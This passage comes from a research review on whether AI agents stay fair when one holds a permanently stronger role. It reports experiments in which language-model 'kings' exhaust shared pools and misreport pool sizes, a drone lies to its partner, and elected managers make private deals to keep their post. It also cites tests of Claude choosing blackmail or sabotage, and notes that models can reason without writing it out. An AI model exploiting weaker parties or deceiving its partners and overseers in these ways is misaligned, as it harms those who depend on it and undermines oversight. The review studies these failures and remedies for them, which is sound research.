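The most direct measure is the amount given. Its full distribution should be reported as well as its average, because runs can settle on different outcomes. For example, the pairs in Zheng and colleagues' work settled on offers of either 5 or 3, so an average of 4 would describe none of them.

The second measure is how evenly the payoffs are divided. Hughes and colleagues use an index based on the Gini coefficient:

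E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2N Σᵢ Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the total reward of agent i and N is the number of agents. An equal division scores 1. With two players, a split of 8 and 2 scores 0.7, and a split of 10 and 0 scores 0.5, which is the lowest possible score when no reward is negative. Someone who expects a scale from 0 to 1 could easily mistake complete exploitation for moderate fairness. The index also has no value when every offer fails and both players get nothing.

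Rotation can distort this index. Suppose a policy never gives anything. Over 20 rounds with alternating roles, each copy earns 100 units and the index is 1. With fixed roles, the same policy earns one copy 200 units and the other nothing, and the index falls to 0.5. Calculating the index for each round and then averaging avoids the problem, because it gives 0.5 in both cases.

The third measure is total payoff. A high equality score may come from refusals or fines that leave everyone with little, and only the total shows this. In games where gifts grow when given, the total also distinguishes a policy that shares equally from one that gives everything away to produce the most units.

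### How many training runs are enough

Ten thousand test rounds with one policy measure that policy precisely but give little evidence about the training method, because another run with a different random seed may produce a policy that behaves differently. The sample size for judging a method is therefore the number of independent training runs, which is often small in this field. Agapiou and colleagues, for example, trained each of their baseline methods three times per game.

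Suppose a researcher trains five policies in each of two regimes and calls a policy fair if it gives at least 4 units in the permanent strong role without a veto. All five from one regime pass, and three of the five from the other. There are 45 ways to place the two failures among the ten policies, and in 20 of them both failures land in the same regime. If the regimes were equally good, a difference this large would therefore appear 44 per cent of the time. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, and the table gives its result, the p-value, for other outcomes:

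| Fair policies, one regime | Fair policies, other regime | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.44 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.008 |
| 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 0.017 |

Five runs are enough to detect a complete reversal, but usually not enough to detect a method that fails 40% of the time. That failure rate is easy to detect with 15 runs per regime.

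A comparison based on few runs can also show a difference that does not exist. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten runs of one algorithm, all with identical settings on a simulated running task, into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016).

For comparing average gifts, the usual formula for the number of runs in each regime is

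n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

where Δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation between runs, and z₁ and z₂ depend on the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a miss. With the common choices of 5 and 20 per cent, (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.8. If gifts vary between runs by 1 unit, detecting a difference of 1 unit takes 16 runs per regime, and half a unit takes 63. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, warns against using the variation within a run for σ, which would make far too few runs look sufficient. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, add that such calculations can mislead when the data violate a test's assumptions. Runs that end up either fair or selfish, with little in between, are a likely example, and counting the fair ones is then safer than comparing averages.

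Comparing two deployment conditions requires a different test because the same policies appear in both. If five policies all share in the familiar condition and all stop when the role becomes permanent, the p-value is 2 × (½)⁵ = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With six policies, the same result would give 0.03.

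## How language models behave when one of them holds power

Experiments with language models come close to testing what happens when one agent becomes the stronger one. Researchers can give the same model an equal role in one game and a stronger role in another, tell it which role it holds, and compare its behavior. The models are frozen policies, since their weights do not change during play, but they can respond to what they read about earlier rounds. No developer is known to have trained any of these models by role-symmetric self-play on sharing games or with an inequity-aversion penalty, so the results cannot show that either method fails. They can help answer the broader question of whether a model that cooperates with its equals also cooperates when it holds power.

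### A shared pool with a boss or a king

In SovSim, the simulation that Borah built, four copies of one model share a pool of 120 units for up to 12 rounds. Agents take units in multiples of 3, and whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of 120. If they take 60 units between them, the pool refills completely. If they leave fewer than 12, it is gone for good. An agent's payoff in each round is

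units it took / 3 + units left in the pool / 4

An agent that takes 3 more units earns 1 from them but lowers every agent's share of the remainder, including its own, by 0.75. It gains 0.25 overall, while the other three lose 2.25 in total. In a single round, a selfish agent would therefore take as much as it could.

In the first version of the game, all four agents choose at the same time and may take up to 30 units each. In the others, three weak agents (workers under a boss, peasants under a king) choose before the strong one. The boss has the same limit as the workers, while a king may take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also announces the size of the pool first, truthfully or not. The table shows in how many of five runs the pool lasted all 12 rounds:

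| Model | Equal roles | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
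| **All models (of 55)** | 52 | 36 | 15 | 7 |

The survival rate was on average 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than with equal roles, 72.7 per cent lower with a king and 87.3 per cent lower with a king who could misreport.

A pool can survive even when the agents share it unfairly. GPT-5's boss took about 30 units in every round and its workers about 9 each. Together they took 57, just under the 60 that the pool could replace, so it lasted only because the workers took much less than the boss. With these amounts, the boss earns 25.75 per round and each worker 18.75. The Gini-based equality index was still 0.94, because all four agents share the remainder equally, which makes up most of their earnings.

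Even when the agents had equal roles, cooperation depended on having another round to come. The groups of Llama, Grok and Gemini agents each earned a total of 920 in every such run. Four agents earn exactly that if each takes 15 units for 11 rounds and 30 in the last, when there is no future supply to protect.

### Two models with a king

GPT-4o and GPT-5 did equally well with equal roles and with a boss, but only GPT-4o sustained the pool under a king. GPT-4o's peasants took about 12 units each and its king took 15 to 20, so the pool refilled every time. In the final round, the king took about 75, writing in its reasoning that there was now "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration". The peasants' reasoning was similar.

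With GPT-5, the pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. In the first round, the peasants took about 16 units each and the king took about 26, so the pool recovered only to 95. If the king had taken 13, the pool would have refilled completely. The peasants also showed less restraint than GPT-5's workers had under a boss, and they often reasoned that restraint was pointless when the king could take whatever they left. Giving one agent more power can therefore change how the weaker agents behave, as well as how the powerful one does.

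The payoff formula makes it possible to work out what a selfish king who plans ahead would do. Suppose the peasants take 12 units each, leaving 84. The king can take 24 and still let the pool refill, which earns 23 per round. Doing this for 11 rounds and then taking everything in the last earns 281 in total. Taking all 84 units in the first round earns 28 and ends the game. So a purely selfish king would spare the pool until the last round, provided the peasants also held back. (If each of them took 30, the pool would recover to only 60 even if the king took nothing.)

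GPT-4o's king behaved much like this selfish planner, except that it took slightly less than it safely could. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence that it is disposed to share. Gemini's king was an exception. It took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in only one of the 12 rounds, while its peasants did so in every round. But when the same model could misreport the pool, all five runs ended after three rounds.

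### Selfish reasoning and poor planning

The models' written reasoning became more self-interested as the strong role gained power. Borah had two people label 360 samples of reasoning as either prosocial, meaning concerned with others or the group, or individualistic. For the agents in the strong role, the share of prosocial reasoning was:

| Model | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
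| GPT-4o | 78% | 90% | 50% |
| o3 | 83% | 78% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 25% | 0% |

The annotators saw only about ten samples per model, role and game, so small differences mean little. GPT-5's change, however, is too large to dismiss. In most cases, the weak agents' reasoning was more prosocial than the strong agent's in the same game.

Six models also took four tests of the calculations the game requires, each with 50 questions. All of them chose a sustainable plan over an immediate grab in at least 92 per cent of questions. GPT-4o-mini identified a sustainable amount every time, yet in the game its king emptied the pool within a round or two. Borah concludes that the strong agent's behaviour, not poor reasoning, caused the collapses. In support, Borah reports a strong correlation across the six models between the share the leader took and how soon the pool failed (r = −0.93), but part of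 that correlation is automatic, because taking nearly everything ends the game.

The tests are good evidence that the models could do the arithmetic when asked, but it is less clear whether they used it while playing. Mistral's and Gemma's kings took everything in the first round. By the calculation above, a king who does this gives up about nine-tenths of what it could have earned, which is a poor plan even for a selfish agent. The prompts may have encouraged it, since they give the king a "sovereign right" to the remaining pool and a formula for this month's payoff, but no goal for the year as a whole.

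Across the six models, the king announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, usually one that was too low. The instructions had told the king that the announcement did not need to match the true value, so this is better evidence of how the models use permission to deceive than of whether they would deceive without it. A king who could misreport took a larger share than an ordinary king, and payoffs were less equal, but the difference in how long the pool lasted was not statistically significant.

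### How far the SovSim results go

Five runs per condition are enough to detect GPT-5's change from five survivals to none, but not GPT-4o's from five to three. The five runs may also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely response every time, and in several conditions all of a model's runs gave identical totals. The agreement among eleven models is more convincing than the repeated runs of any one model.

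The words "king" and "peasant" do not seem to explain the results. When Borah replaced them with neutral labels, GPT-4o still preserved the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini's strong agent still took nearly everything. The experiment shows that cooperation among equals often fails to carry over to unequal roles. But the strong agent never changed places with the others, so the experiment cannot show whether practice in both roles would have helped. Every group also consisted of copies of one model, and none of the games let weak agents punish the strong one.

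Most of the models also date from 2025 or earlier. *SCARCE* (2026) covers newer ones, with coding agents that run on GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 and bid against one another from limited budgets. Average bids fell over time when every agent had the same budget and rose when one agent was richer, most sharply with GPT-5.6 Luna. The richer agent may have made the others more aggressive. However, a larger budget is a milder kind of power, since it gives an agent no right to take what others have left, and average bids do not show how equal the agents' final outcomes were.

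### People in the same roles

SovSim is based on an experiment with 280 people, reported in *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011). They played a single round in anonymous groups of four, with the same payoff formula, in dollars. A group could earn between $40 and $120. Groups with a king earned significantly less than groups of equals. The difference was small enough to be due to chance when the group had a boss, although there were only eight groups with a boss and nine without.

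The researchers ran a second set of games in which each person started with private money and could contribute it to a group fund. The possible payoffs were the same, and peasants left nearly the same amount for the king in both games. But kings took an average of only $0.63 from the fund that peasants had built up, compared with $18.16 from the shared pool.

Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A peasant who contributes private money has done the king a favour, whereas a peasant who takes a little less from a common pool has only done less harm. The Fehr–Schmidt formula cannot account for the difference because it depends only on final payoffs, which were the same in both games. If language models have learned similar habits from human writing, a model might treat the weak fairly in one version of a game and exploit them in a mathematically identical one.

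The $18.16 figure seems to be the amount kings took beyond the $30 an ordinary player could take, because the paper's graph shows each choice in the pool game as 30 minus the amount taken. Kings would then have taken about $48 of the roughly $70 that the peasants left, which would also fit the paper's statement that kings took more than bosses. Borah treats $18.16 as the full amount and concludes that GPT-4o, whose king took 17.4 units in the first round, came closest to human kings. If human kings took $48, GPT-4o took far less than they did in its first round. However, people played only once, so GPT-4o's last round is the fairer comparison, and in that round it took about 75 units, considerably more than people did.

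### A manager who can fine and reward

Unlike a king, who can take what others leave, agents in other strong roles can only influence what others do. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied one such role, a manager, in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*. Five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to contribute to a fund, which grows by 60 per cent and is then divided equally. Each token contributed returns only 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it, so a selfish agent gives nothing. The manager sees every contribution and can spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards. Each token spent lowers or raises another agent's payoff by 3 tokens.

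How a model behaved as an ordinary player did not predict how well it managed. Without a manager or any communication, Grok 3 contributed in only 16 per cent of cases, but groups it managed earned nearly as much per agent as those managed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best manager. GPT-4o contributed almost every time as an ordinary player but was not among the strongest elected managers. However, earnings measure a group's productivity, and a manager could achieve high earnings while treating some agents unfairly.

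Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager with making Grok cooperate, because Grok contributed every time when its group had one. But the groups with managers could also communicate, and the comparison groups could not. In a separate experiment, communication alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5 to 95 per cent, so it may account for most of the improvement. The results also varied between experiments, with Gemini 2.5 Flash contributing in 96 per cent of cases in one and 55.5 per cent in another under what appear to be the same conditions.

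When the elected manager received a salary of 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began offering private deals to win or keep the job. Claude and Qwen, which already made such deals, made more of them, while GPT-4o never made any. Groups whose agents all ran the same model never replaced a sitting manager in 27 elections. One agent may therefore keep the stronger role even when the rules allow roles to rotate.

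### Bargaining models that ignore their advantage

Language models do not always use the power they have. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, had copies of four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so an even split meant a price of $230,000. In some negotiations, one side was strong, with a good alternative and plenty of time, or weak, with a poor alternative and little time. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the models also had information about the house and its neighbourhood:

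| Situation | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Strong buyer | 230 | 235 | 225 | 235 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235 | 225 | 233.8 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay a lower price. Of the eight comparisons in the table, only GPT-4.1-mini as a buyer shows this pattern. Five show no difference, and both of o4-mini's show the opposite. Shah and colleagues also report that the models tended to concede faster when strong than when weak.

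The models were mostly insensitive to power, but that doesn't make them fair. Many negotiations ended at $225,000 or $235,000, where one side gets the whole $10,000 that the two could have shared. People who negotiated over the same house with no advantage on either side usually settled at $230,000. A more capable negotiator might be more sensitive to power than these models were.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models, including GPT-5.2, in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew how much demand there would be, but both sides were told how much each would lose by waiting. In bargaining theory, the side that loses less has more power because it can hold out longer. The researchers traced some of the variation in how the models divided the gains to features of the experiment, and the announced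 losses from waiting accounted for 90 per cent of that portion.

The two results may differ because Liang and Xu tested larger models, or because they stated each side's patience as a number in the payoff rules, while Shah and colleagues described strength in words. When two copies of one model negotiated, the buyer's average share of the gains also varied with the model's maker, from 40 per cent with OpenAI's models to 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. A model can therefore favour one role even when it plays both sides, as the self-trained car sellers in an earlier section did.

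### Power from private information

An agent may be stronger only because it knows more, not because it has extra moves. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with two simulated drones exploring a grid of cells worth between −1 and 2 points. One drone could see the whole map and had to tell the other the values of certain cells. The drone receiving this information chose first. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

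The better-informed drone gave false values in 72 of 128 reports, and did so in all eight runs. In one round, it described a cell worth 2 as worth 0 and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. Its partner chose the cell worth 1, and the first drone took the one worth 2. The team scored 3, the same as if the partner had known the truth and taken the better cell, so the team score alone would not have revealed the problem. This lie was consistent with the drone's instructions, which ranked its own score below the team's but gave no weight to honesty or to its partner's share.

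In a second experiment, a supplier that knew its own costs and a purchaser that knew its own budget negotiated over a possible gain of 80. The researchers gave the supplier more and more information about the purchaser. The supplier took its largest share when it knew the purchaser's full budget, 56 per cent of the gain in one version and 68 per cent in the other. A supplier making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to a purely selfish purchaser could have taken nearly all of the gain. The purchaser in this experiment could refuse every offer, which may have limited the supplier's share.

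Giving the supplier more information did not steadily increase its share. A vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. In that second version, when the supplier knew for certain that the purchaser was in a hurry and had no other supplier, the two sides almost never reached a deal. Huang and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so their results are better evidence that exploitation can happen than of how much information it requires.

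### Dictators that usually share

Language models look much fairer in the dictator game, where one player has all the power, than in SovSim. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) asked eight models to divide an amount, usually $10, between themselves and another participant. To reduce the effect of wording, they wrote ten neutral versions of the request and repeated each up to ten times. Most models typically split the money equally. When they did not, they more often gave away the larger share than kept it, although a small Qwen model more often kept it. People give away about 28 per cent on average, according to a review of human experiments that the researchers cite.

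Nobody can refuse these offers, so fear of a veto cannot directly explain them. But the models also had little reason to be selfish. The money was imaginary, the game lasted one round, and the prompt asked directly how to divide the money. A king in SovSim is given a payoff formula and decides how much to take from a pool, and may never treat that choice as a question of fair division.

Some models' generosity also depended heavily on the prompt. The system prompts used for DeepSeek and Grok each made several other models more generous. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an equal split throughout, but how much Gemini gave away changed with the amount, the unit and small differences in wording. It gave away far more when the request used "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". Companies write their own system prompts when they deploy these models, so an even split under a neutral prompt may not predict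 what the deployed agent does.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for what inside a model leads it to give. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 100 units to divide. On average, it gave away 49.1 per cent when told to act generously, 22.1 per cent when told to act selfishly, and 46.4 per cent when given neither instruction. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find the 2,048 features whose activity differed most between the generous and selfish cases.

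The model gave more when the researchers kept the selfish instruction but replaced these features' activity with values recorded under the generous instruction. The opposite replacement made it give less. About a third of the features produced nearly the whole effect. Those most active in tasks that need step-by-step reasoning had the largest effect. Switching them to their selfish values lowered gifts by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points for the same number of features chosen at random from the rest.

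The researchers also combined the important features into a single adjustment and applied it in other games. In a trust game, where a player invests money with a partner who may return some of it, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without the adjustment, 43.2 per cent with it, and 2.8 per cent with its opposite. In the ultimatum game, the model's offers and the lowest offers it would accept moved in the same direction. Answers to three reasoning puzzles hardly changed, so the adjustment did not simply make the model produce larger numbers.

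This suggests that sharing in different games depends partly on the same internal features, whether or not the other player has a veto, and is some evidence that the model did not learn a separate habit for each game. However, the study covers only one small model, and that model was never told that its strong role was permanent. Researchers could check whether telling the model this changes the activity of these features, which might reveal a shift towards selfishness before it appears in the model's offers.

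## Changes to training that may make fairness last

Tests can reveal that an agent stops sharing once its strong role becomes permanent, but they do not tell a designer how to prevent it. Several changes to training might help, although researchers developed most of them for other purposes. None of the studies below trained a policy in rotating roles and then gave it the strong role for good. Some did train agents that were stronger than their partners throughout:

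| Change to training | Problem it addresses | Evidence with a permanently stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Long periods of fixed power | Sharing that depends on rotating roles | None with unfamiliar kinds of power |
| Reasons and advice, for language models | Good behaviour only in familiar cases | None |
| Imagining a swap with the other agent | Disregard for a partner that cannot retaliate | Indirect |
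| Learning what the other agent wants | Misjudging the partner's interests | Two games where only one agent can open a door |
| Rewarding help for the worst off | Weak agents without a veto | Groups with unequal plots or abilities |
| Penalizing power | Dependence on a single partner | One small game, with no measure of fairness |
| Reciprocity through third parties | Partners that cannot return a favour directly | None |

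The heavier penalties that Demir and colleagues gave to influential agents are a further option.

### Practising permanent power

The most direct change is to train with alternating roles in some episodes and permanent roles in others. In the permanent-role episodes, one copy of the policy holds the strong role throughout, and both copies receive this information as input. If each copy is strong in half of these episodes, the policy still plays every role equally often.

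A period of fixed roles has to be long compared with how far ahead the agent looks. With a discount factor γ and equal rewards in every round, the rounds after the first k make up a fraction γᵏ of the total discounted reward. To bring that fraction below 1 per cent, the period must last at least 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 rounds at γ = 0.99. With a period of only 50 rounds at γ = 0.99, later rounds would still make up 61 per cent of the total, so the agent might share because it expects to be weak later. Ending the episode before the roles change avoids this.

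The reward must also favour sharing in the fixed episodes, for example through a guilt weight above ½. Otherwise the agent only learns to give nothing in them. These episodes should not be rare, because training may then leave the agent with the wrong goal, as it did in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes.

A policy might still learn to share only in situations from its training. A researcher can check this by training it with three of the four sources of power and testing it with the fourth. For example, the policy could train with larger payoffs, stronger actions and the last move, then be tested in a game where only it observes how many units there are to divide. Holding out each source in turn, with 15 training runs each, would take 60 runs.

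### What carries over in language models

Nobody seems to have run that experiment on fairness. The closest evidence comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, who studied how training on one kind of ethical problem affects a language model's behaviour in another. Their main test put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They compared several sets of training examples, measured in tokens (short pieces of text):

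| Extra training | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model acts well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values (about 30 million) | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations (85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma (3 million) | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user has the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, which is much less like the test. Even so, these examples worked as well as about 28 times as much training on dilemmas similar to the test, and the resulting model also did best on a broader audit of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered, since misconduct rose to 19 per cent when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

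Adding descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to the training also made the model's test results improve faster.

By analogy, a developer could train a model to advise a large buyer on how to treat small suppliers, then test it as the king in Borah's shared-pool game. Training on many copies of that game would be closer to training on dilemmas that resemble the test, and might improve the model's behavior little beyond the game. Kutasov and colleagues did not study sharing or unequal power, so this is a conjecture. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to exploit flaws in its rewards if training encouraged it. A bargaining model that keeps learning from its owner's profits would face similar pressure.

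Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical final training can adopt different values if they were first trained on different documents about their intended behaviour. The same examples of even splits could therefore teach one model to consider weaker parties and another to follow the custom of a particular game, so explaining the splits may matter.

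Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

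Both can be right, because some tests differ more from training than others. A new deception benchmark still tests for deception, whereas a permanent strong role also changes what the agent gains by behaving badly. The successes show that carry-over is possible, but a model still needs to be tested with the kind of power it will have. Reading the model's stated reasons may not be enough either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

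### Imagining a swap

An older approach gives an agent a direct interest in the other agent's position. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, based their method on the golden rule. Their agent uses neural networks to learn two sets of values. The first estimates its own future reward. The second, which it uses to choose actions, also counts the reward it would expect in the other agent's place.

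After each action, the agent constructs an imaginary version of the new situation in which the two have changed places. It then moves the second set of values towards

w × (reward + γ × best value in the real situation) + (1 − w) × γ × best value in the swapped situation

where w is the selfishness weight. (The paper calls it β, which here stands for guilt.) Both "best values" come from the agent's ordinary estimates. At w = 1 this is normal Q-learning, and at w = 0 the agent considers only the other's estimated interests.

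Equal weights, like credit for both copies' rewards in self-play, favour equal shares only if an extra unit is worth less to whoever already has more. Bussmann and colleagues included this condition in one of their two experiments, in which a robot and a simulated human moved around a grid with nine batteries. Each agent's first battery was worth 1 to it, its second 0.9, and so on. Taking all nine would earn the robot 5.4, while a five-four split would be worth 4.0 and 3.4, or 7.4 in total. The robot left more batteries as w fell, and the outcome was most equal at w = 0.5. At 0.25, the robot ended up with less than the human.

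In the other experiment, a robot shared a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. Less selfish robots harmed the cat less often. They also learned more slowly and survived for less time on average, because harming the cat removed the only danger in the room. The human and the cat both moved at random, so only the robot could plan, which gave it a lasting advantage. But the experiments did not formally assign it a strong role.

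The robot could judge harm to the cat because the cat could also harm the robot. Role-symmetric self-play would give an agent similar experience of the weak role, but rotation also makes that role look better than it is when it is permanent. Suppose two copies of a policy that gives nothing swap roles after every round, with γ = 0.9. Being strong now is worth 52.6 units and being weak now is worth 47.4, because the weak copy will be strong in the next round. If the roles are permanent, the values are 100 and 0. An agent that applied the rotating values to a permanently weak partner would conclude that the partner was doing almost as well as itself. Long periods of fixed power in training would correct this, so the two remedies work better together.

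Imagined swaps also fail when the other agent wants different things. Suppose a strong agent that values only apples divides six apples and six pears with a partner that values only pears. The agent could keep all the apples and give away all the pears, so each gets six things it wants. But when it imagines a swap, it assumes that its partner wants apples too. If it weighs both positions equally and each extra apple is worth less than the last, it splits the apples evenly and is indifferent about the pears. If it then keeps the pears, it has given up three apples and its partner still gets nothing it values.

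Bussmann and colleagues mention a similar case in which a robot earns a reward for plugging itself into a wall, something a cat would not enjoy. They suggest combining empathy with methods that infer the other's wishes. They also hand-coded the swap, which used information about the cat even when the robot could not see it.

### Learning what the other agent wants

In *EMOTE*, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues (2023) tried to handle agents that want different things. Their learning agent watches another agent with a fixed policy and trains an "imagination network" to translate that agent's situation into the learner's own terms. If the learner collects green pellets and the other agent collects red ones, the network can learn to swap the colours, so that the learner treats the other agent's interest in a red pellet as equivalent to its own interest in a green one.

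The network learns by reducing

(1 − v) × error in predicting the other's action + v × size of the change to the situation

where v is a weight between 0 and 1. The first part makes the learner's preferred action in the translated situation match what the other agent did. The second discourages unnecessary changes, so walls remain walls and a researcher can see what the network altered. From the translated situations, the method estimates the other agent's rewards and includes them in the learner's own objective.

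Two of the four test games have a fixed imbalance of power. In these games, a door traps either the other agent or one of its pellets, and only the learner can press the button that opens it. The learner loses 1 point for pressing the button and earns 10 for each of its own pellets, and the other agent can do nothing in return. Agents with the new method opened the door at high rates while still completing their own task. In the other two games, the learner can harm the other agent for points, and agents with the new method did so less often than selfish agents.

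This is good evidence that concern for another agent can work without a veto or the expectation of anything in return. It is weaker evidence that fairness lasts, because the learner had this power throughout training and opening the door required little sacrifice. The method also needs access to the other agent's observations and actions, and a separate network for each agent it models.

Weak agents may also reveal little about what they want. In the game where the other agent was behind the door, the network often translated the button into something unimportant. Pressing the button was the only way to free that agent, but Senadeera and colleagues explain that the agent ignored the button because it could not use it. Similarly, a supplier that accepts every low offer because it has no alternative may look satisfied to an agent that judges only by its actions.

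### Rewarding help for the worst off

*Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) bases its reward on Rawls's maximin rule. After each action, an agent compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after. It gets a bonus if the minimum rose, nothing if it stayed the same and a penalty if it fell. In the experiments the bonus was 0.4, and an agent also lost 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did something else.

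Each test group had four agents that foraged for berries and could throw them to one another. In one version, every agent had its own plot and some plots grew more berries than others. In another, tall agents could reach only the berries in trees and short ones only those on the ground. The researchers also recorded which habits became norms, meaning that at least 90 per cent of the group adopted them. One norm was for a healthy agent with berries to throw one when it saw another agent doing badly.

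The table compares these agents with ordinary learners in the version with unequal plots. Well-being is roughly the number of days an agent has left to live, given its health and its berries:

| Measure | Ordinary learners | With the maximin reward |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (Gini index) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| Total well-being | 51.5 | 59.8 |
| Berries eaten by the agent that ate least | 3.8 | 4.5 |

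Every difference except the one in the last row was statistically significant, and these results show that a better-placed agent can learn to help even when nobody can punish it for refusing. However, the ordinary learners also earned 0.5 for throwing a berry, so both groups were directly rewarded for giving. To offset the new bonus, Woodgate and colleagues reduced the maximin group's reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8. This also made throwing more attractive relative to eating, which may account for some of the improvement.

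Another weakness is that the bonus depends on whether the minimum rises, not on how much it rises. In a dictator game with a single gift, giving 1 unit earns the same bonus as giving 5, so an agent that values the bonus at more than 1 unit would give exactly 1. Making the bonus proportional to the increase would fix this. If each unit of increase earned a bonus of more than 1, the agent would do best to give 5.

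### Penalizing power

Other researchers have tried to prevent agents from becoming too powerful. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define one agent's power over another by how much damage it could do in a single step:

power of j over i = i's expected return now − i's expected return if j takes the worst action for i

Each agent then maximizes the sum over time of its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it. If it has several partners, it averages their power over it. For example, suppose one plan earns 3 but lets a partner reduce that to 0, while a second, safe plan earns 2 whatever the partner does. The first is worth 3 − 3λ and the second is worth 2, so the agent chooses the safe plan if λ is above ⅓.

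Li and Dennis trained agents for this in two ways. One method occasionally replaces a partner's action with the most harmful one available. The other calculates the power penalty at every step, which requires a simulator that can go back and try different actions. They tested both in a cooking game where two agents shared all rewards. A shared pot was faster, but either agent could spoil the other's soup by adding the wrong ingredient. These are the averages over five training runs at λ = 0.25:

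| Training | Task reward | Power over one agent | Power over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Harmful actions in training | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Power penalty at every step | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |

With the penalty at every step, the agents gave up a tenth of their reward and reduced power by about 60 per cent, mainly by using separate pots. When the researchers changed the task so that mixing ingredients caused an explosion and a loss of 100,000 points, only the penalty at every step reliably prevented explosions.

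An agent trained this way may avoid depending on one partner, as a supplier does by keeping several customers. But an agent whose position is permanently weak has no safer option to choose. The penalty also gives the strong agent no reason to share, because each agent is penalized only for the power that others have over it.

Applying the penalty to an agent's own power would discourage giving in the dictator game. A dictator that gives 5 could reduce the weak player's payoff to 0, so by this definition it has a power of 5. One that gives nothing has a power of 0, because it cannot make the weak player worse off. If power were instead the difference between the best and worst payoffs the dictator could give the weak player, it would be 10 however much the dictator gave. That measure would identify the strong role correctly, but penalizing it would still give the dictator no reason to share.

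The penalty can even make an agent avoid options that others can veto. Li and Dennis also studied a small game in which one agent divides coins between bins, and any agent assigned to a bin can refuse its contents. A coin in a shared bin can be worth twice as much to the divider as one in its private bin, but the other agent's right to refuse counts as power over the divider, so a large enough penalty would lead the divider to keep its coins in the private bin.

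### Reciprocity through third parties

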